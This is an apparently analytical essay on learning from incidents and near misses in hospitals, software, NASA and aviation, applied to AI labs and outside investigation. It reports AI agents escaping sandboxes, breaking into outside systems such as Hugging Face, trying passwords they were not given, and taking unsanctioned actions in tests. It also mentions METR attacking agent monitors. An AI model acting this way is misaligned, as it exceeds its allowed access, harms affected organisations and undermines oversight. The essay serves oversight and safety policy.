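The most quoted finding comes from *How much of root cause analysis translates into improved patient safety* (Martín-Delgado, Martínez-García and colleagues, 2020), which reviewed 21 studies and found only two that could to some extent show that root cause analysis had made patients safer. This does not mean that the other 19 found no benefit, since the review also included studies of recommendations and interviews with staff. The review concludes that the method is useful for finding causes but not for putting effective measures in place.

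PSNet's *Does root cause analysis improve patient safety?* (2022) summarizes another review, which seems to point the other way. All ten studies in that review, which came from US veterans' hospitals, reported improvements after the hospitals acted on their analyses. But the studies all looked back at past changes, and they measured success in different ways. Hospitals are also more likely to publish a success than a failure, and some may have acted after an unusually bad period, when results might have improved anyway.

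When events are rare, their recurrence is weaker evidence against reviews than it appears. In the hospital that Kellogg and colleagues studied, surgical teams left an object inside a patient 25 times in eight years, although the hospital analyzed each case. The hospital performed about 35,000 operations a year, so this happened roughly once in 11,000 operations, and nobody knows how often it would have happened without the analyses. At about three cases a year, the hospital would need around 15 years of data before a change and 15 years after it to have a good chance of detecting even a halving of the rate. The second wrong lens is stronger evidence against reviews, because investigators had already found that hazard and their measures had left it in place, but it is only one case.

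The lack of good evidence still matters, because investigations take a lot of staff time. Wu and colleagues report estimates of 20 to 90 hours for each one. By 2008 the veterans' hospitals had carried out more than 7,000, which at those rates took between 140,000 and 630,000 hours. Staff could have spent that time on other safety work, so supporters need to show that reviews do more good than the alternatives.

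### Software postmortems

Software companies have dealt with some of these problems. Google tracks the corrective actions in its postmortems, and software engineers can make strong changes quickly and cheaply. For example, a programmer could prevent a repeat of Google's disk-erasing incident by adding a check that rejects empty lists. A hospital that finds a flaw in a catheter, by contrast, has to wait for the manufacturer to fix it.

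But tracking shows only that engineers have finished a task. Google's milder failure three years later is a more useful test of its fixes than most hospitals have of theirs, but it is only one example, and Google chose it.

Research at Microsoft shows where follow-up on software incidents can fail. In 2022 Supriyo Ghosh and colleagues studied the postmortems of severe incidents in Teams, the company's chat and video service. Bugs in code or configuration caused about 40 percent of the incidents, yet engineers ended about 80 percent without fixing code or configuration, for example by returning to an earlier version. That is sensible in an emergency because it restores service sooner, but it leaves the permanent repair as a separate job that has to compete with other work once the emergency is over.

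Yinfang Chen and colleagues studied a year of incidents in Microsoft's email service and found that most recurrences came within 20 days of the previous incident. When a problem returns that soon, a likely explanation is that the permanent fix was not yet in place, even if the engineers had understood the cause. These findings do not show how many incidents the postmortems prevented.

Some of an AI lab's problems are easier to fix than others. Engineers can correct wrong network settings and exposed passwords as they would any other software fault, and add an automatic test that catches the same fault if it returns. A model's tendency to work around restrictions is harder to fix. The lab may have to retrain the model, and better test results in one situation may be weak evidence of how the model behaves in another.

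### The defenders' reply

Defenders of root cause analysis (RCA) answer that the failure of badly run reviews does not show that good ones fail. Patient Safety Solutions' *Trolling the RCA* (2017), a column replying to Peerally, Kellogg and their colleagues, says that "the RCA is not dead". Wachter (2010), in *How root cause analysis can improve patient safety*, reports that the medical center of the University of California, San Francisco, put much more effort into its analyses, and calls this the most important change in its safety work. This judgment, from an experienced physician about his own hospital, is some evidence that the effort helped, but it does not show that fewer patients were harmed.

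There is also evidence that hospital reviews can recommend stronger actions. After US veterans' hospitals began giving a nonmonetary recognition award for prompt and thorough analyses, the share of their action plans with stronger actions rose from 34 percent to 70 percent. That increase does not prove that harm fell.

Critics and defenders of reviews agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Peerally and colleagues call root cause analysis promising, and want trained investigators, pooled analysis of similar events and better follow-up. The National Patient Safety Foundation's guide, which many defenders support, is an attempt to fix some of the same faults. The two sides disagree mainly about how many organizations will run good reviews under ordinary pressures. If a good review requires expert staff, a willing chief executive and a year of follow-up, most organizations may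 never hold one. Mills and colleagues found that hospitals with strong support from senior leaders carried out more of their planned actions, with a correlation of 0.31. This fits both the defenders' view that good management makes reviews work and the critics' view that reviews achieve little without it.

### A study that could decide between them

A randomized trial could settle much of this. Researchers could assign hospitals at random to one of three groups:

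- Hospitals in the first group would carry on with their usual reviews.
- Hospitals in the second would use trained investigators, adopt at least one strong action after each serious event, and check a year later whether the hazard had gone.
- Hospitals in the third would do only the reviews the law requires, and spend the hours saved on looking for patterns across past incidents. Hibbert and colleagues suggest that this may be a better use of time than investigating similar events again and again.

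If the second group had fewer repeat events than the first, defenders would be right that the quality of a review matters. If the third group did at least as well as the second, critics would be right that hospitals should put their effort elsewhere.

The researchers could not rely on incident reports to measure the result, because better reviews might encourage staff to report more. They would need to count events that come to light whether or not staff report them, or use independent checks of patients' records. If each hospital had about three such events a year, the trial would need to follow at least 15 hospitals in each group for a year to have a good chance of detecting a halving of the rate. In practice it would need more, because hospitals differ. *When patients are harmed in hospital, issues aren't always fixed*, published in Pearls and Irritations, describes a related project that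 Australian researchers have begun with four state and territory governments to test ways of improving investigations.

An AI lab could run a similar experiment faster, because it can recreate many of its failures. Suppose its drills turn up 40 flaws in test environments. The lab could randomly assign half of them to its ordinary postmortems and half to postmortems that require a strong action and a test of whether it worked. Six months later, testers who did not know which group each flaw was in could try to reproduce it in the original system, to see whether the fix had lasted, and in other teams' similar systems, to see whether the lesson had reached them.

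## The case for outside investigators and required reporting

A lab that ran this experiment would choose the flaws, pay the testers and decide whether to publish the results. People who want outside investigators see the same conflict of interest in everything a company does to learn from its own failures. The investigators usually work for the organization they are examining, as they do in hospitals. At an AI company, an honest report may delay a product, embarrass the company or help a rival.

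An organization can slowly come to accept a danger, and even honest internal investigators will tend to accept it because they judge it by the same standards as their colleagues. If so, training them better would not be enough.

### How NASA came to accept a known danger

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan called this process the normalization of deviance. A departure from a safety standard gradually comes to seem normal because nothing bad has followed. Her book studies the space shuttle that broke apart 73 seconds after launch in January 1986, killing its seven astronauts.

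The shuttle's booster rockets were built in sections, with rubber O-rings in the joints to keep hot gas from escaping. The designers had assumed that gas would never damage the rings. After the shuttle's second flight, in 1981, engineers found that gas had eroded one. They measured the damage, ran tests in which a more deeply eroded ring still sealed, and noted that each joint had a second ring as a backup. NASA then accepted the erosion as a tolerable risk and kept flying.

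Vaughan found that the same sequence recurred several times over the following years. Engineers saw a sign of danger, acknowledged it officially, reviewed the evidence and accepted the risk, and the shuttle flew again. When worse damage appeared, they compared it with the damage earlier flights had survived rather than with the original assumption that there would be none.

The night before the Challenger launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, warned that cold weather might stop the boosters' O-rings from sealing. *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development* (Barkett, Graham and colleagues, 2026) recounts that pressure from a slipping launch schedule had by then reversed NASA's burden of proof, so the engineers had to show that the launch was unsafe. They had too little data on cold launches to do so, and their own managers withdrew the company's objection.

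Every NASA launch went through a formal readiness review, and by Vaughan's account the people involved mostly followed the rules and sincerely believed the launch was safe. An internal investigation after one of the earlier flights would probably have reached the same conclusion, because the damage was within limits everyone had agreed to.

An AI lab could drift in a similar way. Suppose an agent in a test tries a password that nobody gave it. The team writes up the event, notes that the login failed and carries on. Months later, a newer agent gets into a second machine but changes nothing there, and the team accepts this too because it is only slightly worse than the last case. An outsider is more likely to ask why the lab's agents are trying passwords at all.

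### Four pressures on AI companies

Barkett and colleagues think AI companies show the conditions for this kind of drift. They compare them with the organizations behind Challenger, the 1979 nuclear accident at Three Mile Island, and the two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX in 2018 and 2019, and describe four mechanisms:

- Production pressure makes safety work look like an obstacle. AI companies are racing one another, and governments treat the race as a matter of national security, so a test that might delay a release is unwelcome.
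- False assurance from prior success leads people to treat the absence of disaster as evidence of safety. If a company releases a model and nothing terrible happens, both the model and the tests it passed gain credibility, even if the tests could not have detected the problem.
- Structural secrecy keeps warnings from the people who could act on them. Nobody has to hide anything, because the division of work between safety teams, product teams and executives is enough.
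- Erosion of independent oversight happens when overseers come to depend on the organizations they oversee. AI companies write their own safety policies, run most of the tests and decide whether they have passed.

The paper acknowledges that it has no direct evidence of normalization at any AI company, and that the departures of safety researchers and repeated revisions of safety policies would also be consistent with a company learning under difficult conditions. It also notes that an engineer can measure an eroded O-ring, whereas it is often unclear whether a model's odd behavior is a warning sign. AI companies also employ many people who worry about these risks, more than NASA or Boeing did at a comparable stage.

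Another weakness is that all three cases ended in disaster, so they cannot show how many organizations avoided one under the same pressures. Nearly every large company has deadlines, past successes and departments that do not talk to each other.

Barkett and colleagues propose that researchers check what came before each revision of the companies' safety policies. The companies are probably learning if revisions mostly follow new safety findings, and probably drifting if they mostly follow rivals' releases. One recent change points toward learning. According to the commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic raised its own estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". But the commentary also notes that Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers (automated filters against misuse) that it had not noticed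 earlier.

### How the National Transportation Safety Board works

Barkett and colleagues want AI to have something like the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates aviation accidents and major accidents in other kinds of transport. Congress set it up inside the Department of Transportation in 1967, then made it fully independent with a 1974 law because investigators might need to criticize the department's own rules and inspectors.

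The 737 MAX shows why accident investigators should be independent of the regulator. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for the plane's approval on behalf of the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and a congressional investigation found that FAA managers had overruled their own engineers' concerns. An accident investigator who worked for the FAA would have had to blame their own employer.

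The president nominates the Board's five members and the Senate confirms them. No more than three may belong to the same party. The Board cannot write rules, impose fines or ground a plane. It publishes its findings and makes recommendations, and the Department of Transportation has 90 days to say whether it will follow those addressed to it. One advantage of lacking these powers is that the Board has no rules of its own to defend.

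Its separation from industry is less complete. The Board has only about 400 employees, so it relies on a "party system", in which the airline, the manufacturer and the unions lend it technical experts. They help gather the facts, but the Board's staff write the analysis. *Safety in the Skies* (2000), a report from the policy institute RAND, warned that the companies supplying experts are often the ones that victims' families will sue. An AI investigation would face the same difficulty, because the people who understand a model best usually work for the company that trained it. The Board deals with this by drawing on the companies' knowledge while keeping control of the investigation.

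### Whether the Board prevents accidents

The evidence that the Board's work prevents accidents is mostly circumstantial. US airlines went from February 2009 to January 2025 without a major fatal crash, a far better record than in the 1970s. But since the 1970s airlines have also gotten more reliable engines, better simulators, and instruments that warn pilots of nearby planes and rising ground. Some of those changes followed the Board's recommendations, but others would have come anyway. Because the Board investigates every airline accident in the country, there is no comparison group.

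The Board reports that recipients have adopted about four in five of its recommendations. That is a higher rate than hospitals manage, but it does not show that the changes worked. Adoption can also take more than a decade. After a fuel tank exploded on TWA Flight 800 in July 1996, killing 230 people, the Board recommended within five months that the amount of flammable vapor in planes' fuel tanks be reduced, but the FAA did not issue its rule until 2008.

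The crash that ended the long safe period shows the risk of relying on reports. In January 2025 an Army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The Board's investigators then went through existing records and found 15,214 occasions between October 2021 and December 2024 when a helicopter and an airliner there had come within one nautical mile horizontally and 400 feet vertically, or about 13 a day. In 85 cases they were much closer. The regulator had this data before the crash, but the danger remained.

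The Board has found many specific hazards, so independent investigation has probably made flying safer, though nobody can say by how much. It seems to work best in an industry with a regulator that can turn recommendations into rules, and AI has much less regulation of that kind.

### What METR asked for

The most developed proposal for AI comes from METR, a nonprofit that tests whether advanced models could cause catastrophic harm. On July 28, 2026, METR published *How independent researchers could investigate AI propensities after misalignment incidents*. A week earlier, OpenAI had disclosed that its agents had escaped a test and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR had already documented 44 incidents across the industry in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions.

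According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and independent researchers to lead the investigations of the worst ones, or at least review them in depth.

The first is what the models did and might have done. Investigators would establish which models took part, which safeguards were on, how the agents' reasoning developed, whether they deceived people or colluded, and whether they would have done something worse in slightly different circumstances. The second is why they did it. Investigators would look for training runs that rewarded the behavior, ask whether it appeared suddenly, and judge whether the company's planned fixes would address the cause.

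Investigators would need a lot of access to answer these questions. METR wants them to be able to run every model involved, read complete transcripts or reconstruct the test environment, interview staff, and search the training data for similar behavior. Ideally they could also order ablations, in which a company removes part of the training data to see whether the behavior goes away. METR expects a full investigation to take weeks or months, and suggests that a narrower one could establish the basic facts sooner.

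Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) goes further and argues for outside evaluators who have the same access as employees throughout a model's development. Apollo points out that testing a finished model just before release could not have caught the Hugging Face intrusion, which arose much earlier. Apollo sells monitoring software and is trying to become such an evaluator, so it stands to gain from the proposal, but its point about timing is sound.

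### What access outsiders got

Two inquiries in 2026 show how much access companies have been willing to grant. In the first, two METR employees and a METR contractor from the safety research group Redwood Research worked on OpenAI's premises to investigate the Hugging Face intrusion. They describe their work in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026). The second is METR's inquiry into four incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real systems during tests. Anthropic announced this inquiry in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

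| | What METR proposed | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Weeks or months | Six days on site, in three visits | Eight weeks, extendable by agreement |
| Records | Complete transcripts or environments | About 1,300 transcripts, nearly all from one week, and over 70,000 agent messages and files | Transcripts from beyond the period of the incidents |
| Staff | Interviews | Staff answered questions | Staff may share confidential information |

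OpenAI had originally planned for two days. It invited the investigators back twice and gave them more data after they pointed out gaps. They say this greatly improved the report. But OpenAI limited the inquiry to seven questions and to the period from June 26 to July 13. These limits excluded earlier incidents during training, the later compromise of OpenAI's own systems, the company's internal investigation and its planned fixes.

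The security writer Davi Ottenheimer, a harsh critic of the arrangement, points out in *METR DFIR Role* (2026) that the investigators could not run the main model involved, that their scope excluded how the behavior arose in training, and that for the first two visits they had only 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected. Under these terms, the investigators could answer much of METR's first set of questions, about what the agents did, but almost none of the second, about what in training had caused it and whether OpenAI's fixes would work.

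OpenAI could also remove any nonpublic information from the report except a general account of the scope and terms. The investigators' private report quoted over 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning, and OpenAI let them publish 30. They state that nothing important to their conclusions is missing, except where they say so. METR took no payment, as is its policy, but the team used about $400,000 of free computing credits from OpenAI.

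Wijk and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that they knew a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in again, and that this affected some of their judgment calls during drafting and redaction. They stand by their conclusions, and there is no sign that they hid anything. But accident investigators with a legal right of access do not face this pressure, because they do not need an airline to invite them back.

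Anthropic's terms look much closer to the proposal. Anthropic says it intends to give METR as much time as METR thinks it needs. Eight weeks from the September 9 announcement was early November, and METR does not seem to have published its findings by early December. When it does, readers can compare an internal and an outside account of the same incidents, which would be some of the first direct evidence of how much outside investigators add.

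Government investigators are not always outsiders either. In August 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 had taken unsanctioned actions affecting real people and organizations in nine of 43 test runs. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) explains that AISI was running the test and had deliberately left internet access on, as it usually did at the time. AISI was therefore partly investigating its own procedures, a problem the NTSB avoids because it does not operate planes.

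### What outsiders have found

Outside reviewers have already reached more critical conclusions than the companies did. In October, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. The three METR researchers thought the claim was probably right, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to do such harm. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and were not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

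This was a light review, based only on Anthropic's internal report, and the company had the right to veto it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. Anthropic deserves credit for allowing such a critical review to appear, but when publication depends on a company's permission, the public will not know about the reviews that the company blocks.

A second review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), followed in November with better access. It agreed that catastrophic risk from the models in use in mid-July was low, but said they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. METR staff have also spent three weeks at Anthropic attacking the systems that monitor its agents, and three weeks doing the same at OpenAI with a Redwood employee. They found new weaknesses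 both times.

Outside investigators can help even before they start work. Anthropic found the fourth of its incidents while assembling transcripts for METR, when it noticed a set that its first search had missed. Noticing is the first of the seven steps of learning, and Anthropic might not have gone back to its records so soon if nobody outside the company had asked for them.

This evidence shows that capable outsiders, even with only a few weeks and limited access, find things the companies had missed or had presented more favorably, but it doesn't prove that outside investigation makes AI safer.

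### What companies must report

Outside investigators can only examine incidents they hear about, so supporters also want laws that require companies to report them. Two such laws now apply to the largest AI developers.

The EU's AI Act requires providers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office, part of the European Commission, "without undue delay". An incident is serious if it leads, directly or indirectly, to death or serious harm to someone's health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. A voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have signed, turns this into deadlines for a first report:

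- two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure
- five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, including theft of the model itself
- ten days for a death
- fifteen days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment

Under the code, companies also send updates at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days of resolving the incident.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of frontier models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering them. Frontier models are those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, developers must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. Three of the four kinds of critical incident require actual harm: tampering with or theft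 of a model that leads to death or injury, loss of control of a model that leads to death or injury, and harm from a catastrophic risk. The law defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage.

The fourth kind comes closest to covering near misses, because it can apply even if nobody is hurt. It applies when a model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. But the developer is the first to judge whether the risk has materially increased, and an organization that has come to see such behavior as normal is likely to decide that it has not.

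Most near misses fall outside both laws. In the invented case of the coding agent, the patient's death would be reportable in Europe and probably in California. The ten-minute deletion might count as a serious cybersecurity breach under the European code, but it probably wouldn't count as a critical incident in California unless the agent had also deceived the lab. The failed login would not be reportable under either. The European code mentions near misses only as supporting information in a company's report of a serious incident they may be connected with.

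US aviation rules handle this better by listing events that people can recognize without estimating the risk. Even if nobody is hurt, airlines must immediately notify the NTSB of events such as fires in flight, flight control failures, and runway incursions in which a crew has to act at once to avoid a collision. An AI version of the list might include any case in which an agent reaches an outside system from a sandbox, uses a password it was not given, or alters its own logs.

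OpenAI also adopted voluntary reporting deadlines in September 2026. Such deadlines can cover events that the law does not, but a company can drop them when they become inconvenient.

Neither law creates a body like the NTSB. The European Commission can appoint independent experts to evaluate a model, but under the code of practice the company writes the root cause analysis itself. California keeps individual reports out of its public records and will publish anonymized summaries from 2027, so other labs may learn little from them. In *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, Painter (2026) of METR told a subcommittee that policymakers need reliable facts about what AI systems have actually done.

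### The replies

For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could speed up other AI developers. Anyone who fears a race between labs should take that argument for secrecy seriously, but a company could use it to hide almost anything. METR was at least able to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and say whether its own conclusions depended on them.

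Aviation offers a compromise in which investigators see much more than the public does. The NTSB's investigators hear the cockpit recordings, but the Board publishes only a written transcript, and the law limits what it may reveal about a company's trade secrets. The important difference from AI is that the Board, not the airline, decides what goes into the report.

Security is a harder problem. Outsiders who can run unreleased models and search training data attract thieves, and in August METR disclosed two security incidents. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, but a nonprofit will struggle to match a large company's defenses. Having investigators work on the company's premises and machines, as they did at OpenAI, reduces this risk but makes them more dependent on the company.

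A shortage of qualified people is a bigger obstacle to outside investigations than money. The $400,000 in credits for the OpenAI inquiry is trivial for a large lab, and METR raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. But few people can do this work, and the labs want to hire them too. According to Ottenheimer, METR has advertised for a cyberforensics specialist at a salary of $402,000 to $579,000. The same few organizations keep appearing in these inquiries, so a law requiring an outside investigation of every incident would quickly overwhelm them. Investigating the worst cases and a random sample of the rest would make more sense, and would also let regulators check whether companies were grading their incidents honestly.

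Internal teams can also work faster. They know the systems, can read the logs without asking permission, and can fix a flaw the same day. A full NTSB investigation usually takes one to two years, and by then an AI company may have replaced the model several times. After finding its fourth incident, Anthropic searched roughly 481 million transcripts, which outsiders could hardly have started doing without the company's help.

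But internal investigations can be slow or reach the wrong conclusion. OpenAI took at least a week to realize that its own models had carried out the Hugging Face intrusion, and by then Hugging Face had contacted the FBI. Anthropic's first report, in July, described its incidents as closer to operational failures, in which the models had believed they were in a simulation. In September it withdrew that judgment, concluding that the models had been reckless and had explained away evidence that the targets were real. Anthropic deserves credit for correcting itself without waiting for METR's findings. The company should contain the danger at once and preserve the records, and outsiders should check its explanation afterwards.

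Outside investigators also cannot force an organization to change. After a presidential commission investigated the Challenger accident and published its findings, NASA redesigned the joint that held the O-rings, but it kept judging the risk of known damage by the flights that had survived it. Insulating foam had come off on many shuttle flights, and NASA gradually stopped treating it as a danger to the crew. In 2003, 17 years after Challenger, a piece of foam damaged Columbia's wing during launch, and the shuttle broke apart on its return to Earth.

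## Whether people read a near miss as a warning or as a success

In October 2002, three months before Columbia's last flight, a piece of foam broke off during the launch of another shuttle, Atlantis, and damaged one of its boosters. University of Colorado Denver's *Business School researcher finds organizations learn more from failure than success* (2010) recounts that Atlantis completed its mission and NASA did little to follow up on the warning. Foam then caused the loss of Columbia. Afterward, according to strategy+business' *Making the Most of Failure*, a commission went through 30,000 documents, held more than 200 interviews and recommended 29 changes.

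A review can only help if somebody thinks the event needs one. In the training experiments the researchers made that judgment, but in ordinary work people often fail to see a problem in something that ended well.

### Experiments with NASA staff and students

Dillon and Tinsley (2008), in *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, asked students and NASA employees and contractors to rate a fictional project manager. The two researchers and Peter Madsen described the scenario in a 2011 article for *Harvard Business Review*. The manager was preparing to launch an unmanned spacecraft and, short of time, had skipped the investigation of a possible design flaw and gone without a peer review. Everyone read about the same decisions, but there were three different endings:

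- The spacecraft worked.
- The flaw caused a problem after launch, but the spacecraft could still send back its data because of how it happened to be lined up with the sun.
- The flaw caused the same problem, the alignment was unlucky, and the mission failed.

Participants rated the manager about as highly after the near miss as after the success, but their ratings after the failure were significantly different. The near miss should have counted against the manager because it proved the flaw was real, whereas in the successful version nobody could tell whether the skipped investigation would have found anything.

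Dillon and Tinsley then tested whether near misses lead people to take more risk. Participants operated an imaginary Mars rover and decided each day whether to drive. According to the paper's supplement, everyone received the same failure data, but one group also read a paragraph saying that the rover had already come through sandstorms unharmed. Participants then learned that a severe storm was almost certain and had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels. About three quarters of those who had read about the earlier storms drove on, compared with 13 percent of the others.

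Dillon and Tinsley concluded that the people who drove on had not necessarily lowered their estimate of the probability of damage. The same probability just felt less dangerous. They suggest that people get this feeling by association with past outcomes but estimate the probability by applying rules. Lowering the estimate would have been defensible. If each storm really had a 40 percent chance of wrecking the wheels, a rover would survive three of them only about 22 percent of the time (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.6), so three escapes would be some evidence that 40 percent was too high.

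Engineers at an AI lab might give the same probability of a sandbox escape in every quarterly risk assessment while becoming more willing to run risky tests. A lab that wants to check its own attitudes to risk would do better to look at which tests its engineers choose to run than at the probabilities they give.

Expertise does not seem to stop people from reading a near miss as a success. Newswise describes a 2011 study by Dillon, Tinsley and Matthew Cronin that included professional risk analysts and members of the public. In both groups, people who had a near miss with flood damage in the exercise chose less insurance than those who had not, and some chose none. Participants were also less willing to evacuate from a hurricane if they had previously escaped one by chance.

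All these choices were hypothetical, and the effect may be weaker when the danger is real. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study of two hurricanes that threatened South Carolina in 1996. Many residents evacuated before Bertha, which struck North Carolina instead. When Fran approached later that year, the needless evacuation played only a minor role in residents' decisions. But hurricanes come with official warnings and constant news coverage, and a failed login inside a lab gets neither.

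### How wording changes the response

People can usually describe a near miss either as a disaster that did not happen, which makes the system look resilient, or as a disaster that almost happened, which makes it look vulnerable. *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making* (Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin, 2012) tested both descriptions in three settings: a household deciding whether to flee a hurricane, a Caribbean cruise in hurricane season, and deep-water oil drilling. The participants differed in how much they knew about such hazards.

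In each setting, people who saw the near miss as a disaster that did not happen took fewer precautions against the next hazard than people who saw it as a disaster that almost happened. The second group was about as likely to take precautions as people who had heard of no near miss, so describing the event as almost a disaster mostly removes the false comfort a near miss can give.

According to Dillon, mentioning the harm that an event could have caused is enough to make people see it as a vulnerability. In the invented case of the agent that tried a stolen password, an engineer could write either of these sentences in the log:

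- "The agent tried an old password on a second machine, and the machine refused it."
- "One day earlier, the agent could have entered a machine that holds a hospital's live appointment records."

Both are true. A manager skimming a weekly summary would probably pass over the first and ask about the second.

The more alarming description may make people more reluctant to report a near miss. *Resilience vs. vulnerability* (Jung, 2021) studied near-miss reporting in radiation oncology. Whether staff felt safe admitting mistakes hardly mattered to reporting when chance had stopped an error long before it could reach a patient, but it mattered a great deal when the error had nearly reached the patient. *Learning From Mistakes Before You Make Them*, a blog post on the study, quotes the researchers calling this a "huge effect." In a team where people fear blame, the near misses that would teach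 the most are therefore the most likely to go unreported.

A lab could deal with this by having the person who reports an event give only the facts. A reviewer would then add a sentence on how close the event came to causing harm and what prevented the harm.

### Rockets, airlines and drug companies

Studies of real organizations point the same way as the experiments, but some of them have serious statistical problems.

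The best-known study, *Failing to Learn?* (Madsen and Desai, 2010), covers more than 4,600 orbital launches in nine countries from 1957 to 2004, including 426 failures. Organizations that had suffered failures were less likely to fail later. After a year, they appeared to retain 89 percent of what they had learned from a failure, compared with 34 percent of what they had learned from a success. According to strategy+business, they learned poorly from near misses and small failures.

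These figures may be partly an artifact of the method. *The Empirics of Learning from Failure* examines the usual statistical model in this field, which predicts each outcome from the running totals of past successes and past failures. The model can show learning from failure even if rockets fail at random 1 percent of the time and nobody learns anything. If the launches are grouped by how many failures came before them, each group is a run of successes that ends in a failure, because a failure moves the next launch into a new group. So within each group, the failure always comes when the total of past successes is at its highest. The model therefore estimates that successes make failure more likely and, to compensate, that failures make it less likely.

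The paper then applies the model to liver transplants, counting a death within a day as a failure. The model showed about twice as much "learning" when deaths were assigned at random as it did with the real deaths. A better test, on more than 111,000 transplants, compared each operation with the one before it at the same hospital. After a patient had died within a day, the next patient was, if anything, slightly more likely to die too. The 89 and 34 percent figures therefore deserve little weight, but these results don't refute the launch study. It used a more elaborate model, and engineers investigate a lost rocket far more thoroughly than surgeons can investigate most deaths.

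*Airline Safety Improvement Through Experience with Near‐Misses* (Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley, 2016) examined the safety records of 64 US airlines from 1990 to 2007. The airlines became safer after their own accidents and after other airlines' accidents. They also learned from near misses of kinds that had caused accidents before, such as fires on board and ice on the wings, but not from kinds that had not yet caused an accident. *Airlines aren't learning enough from near misses, research says* (2016) gives examples of the latter kinds, including a crew member falling ill, faults in cockpit displays, and a plane rolling on the runway when it should be stationary.

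The airlines' priorities were partly sensible. Crews make at least one potentially hazardous error on 68 percent of flights, so nobody could study every error, and it is reasonable to start with the kinds that have killed people. An AI lab cannot safely do the same, because AI agents are new and few kinds of agent misbehavior have caused a disaster yet. A lab that waited for each kind to cause one would ignore almost everything its agents did wrong, including signals like those OpenAI missed before the Hugging Face intrusion.

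Madsen suggests that airlines should look especially at events they have come to accept as normal. Barkett and colleagues worry about the same gradual acceptance at AI companies.

Even when an organization treats an event as a serious failure, its attention fades. Pamela Haunschild, Francisco Polidoro and David Chandler studied 146 drug companies in *Organizational Oscillation Between Learning and Forgetting* (2015). Between 1997 and 2004, 48 of them had a serious error, such as having to withdraw a drug for safety reasons. Afterwards, these 48 applied for fewer patents, ran more drug tests and published more articles on new clinical trials. Over time this shift toward safety weakened, and other priorities returned. The researchers blame staff turnover, new leaders, pressure from investors, and long periods without errors, according to the University of Texas at Austin's *On Anniversary of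 Challenger Explosion, Study Examines Why Organizations Repeat Big Mistakes*.

Other factors could explain part of this pattern. A company that loses a drug also loses revenue, which could reduce its patent applications, and regulators may demand the extra trials. Still, if attention fades after an error that makes a company lose a product, a near miss that causes no loss is unlikely to hold people's attention for longer. This is another reason to prefer strong corrective actions, which keep working after people stop thinking about the event.

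### What three near misses imply about the risk

Suppose a lab's agents try to send data out of a sandbox three times in ten weeks. Each time, the last safeguard stops them. The lab knows from testing that this safeguard fails one time in ten.

Ten weeks without a harmful event are weak evidence that the risk is close to zero, though a manager who counts only harmful events may conclude that it is. If harmful events happened at an average rate of 0.3 a week, there would still be a 5 percent chance of seeing none in ten weeks. The record therefore rules out little except rates above about one every three weeks.

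The crossings allow a much better estimate:

expected harmful events per week = crossings per week × chance that the safeguard fails = 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.03

That is about 1.6 harmful events a year, with a 79 percent chance of at least one. Yet three crossings in a row would end harmlessly 73 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). After three crossings, the lab would probably have a clean record even if a harmful event was likely within the year.

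The estimate depends heavily on the safeguard, as the table shows.

| Chance that the safeguard fails | Harmful events per week | Harmful events per year | Chance that all three crossings end harmlessly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.003 | 0.16 | 97% |
| 1 in 10 | 0.03 | 1.6 | 73% |
| 1 in 3 | 0.1 | 5.2 | 30% |
| 1 in 2 | 0.15 | 7.8 | 13% |

If the safeguard is weaker than the lab thinks and fails one time in three, the risk is more than three times as high, but the lab would still have had a 30 percent chance of seeing three successes in a row. Three successes are too few to tell a good safeguard from a mediocre one. To be 95 percent confident from successes alone that the safeguard fails less than one time in ten, the lab would need to see it hold 29 times in a row. Engineers should run those trials on purpose, in a copy of the environment, instead of waiting for agents to test the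 safeguard.

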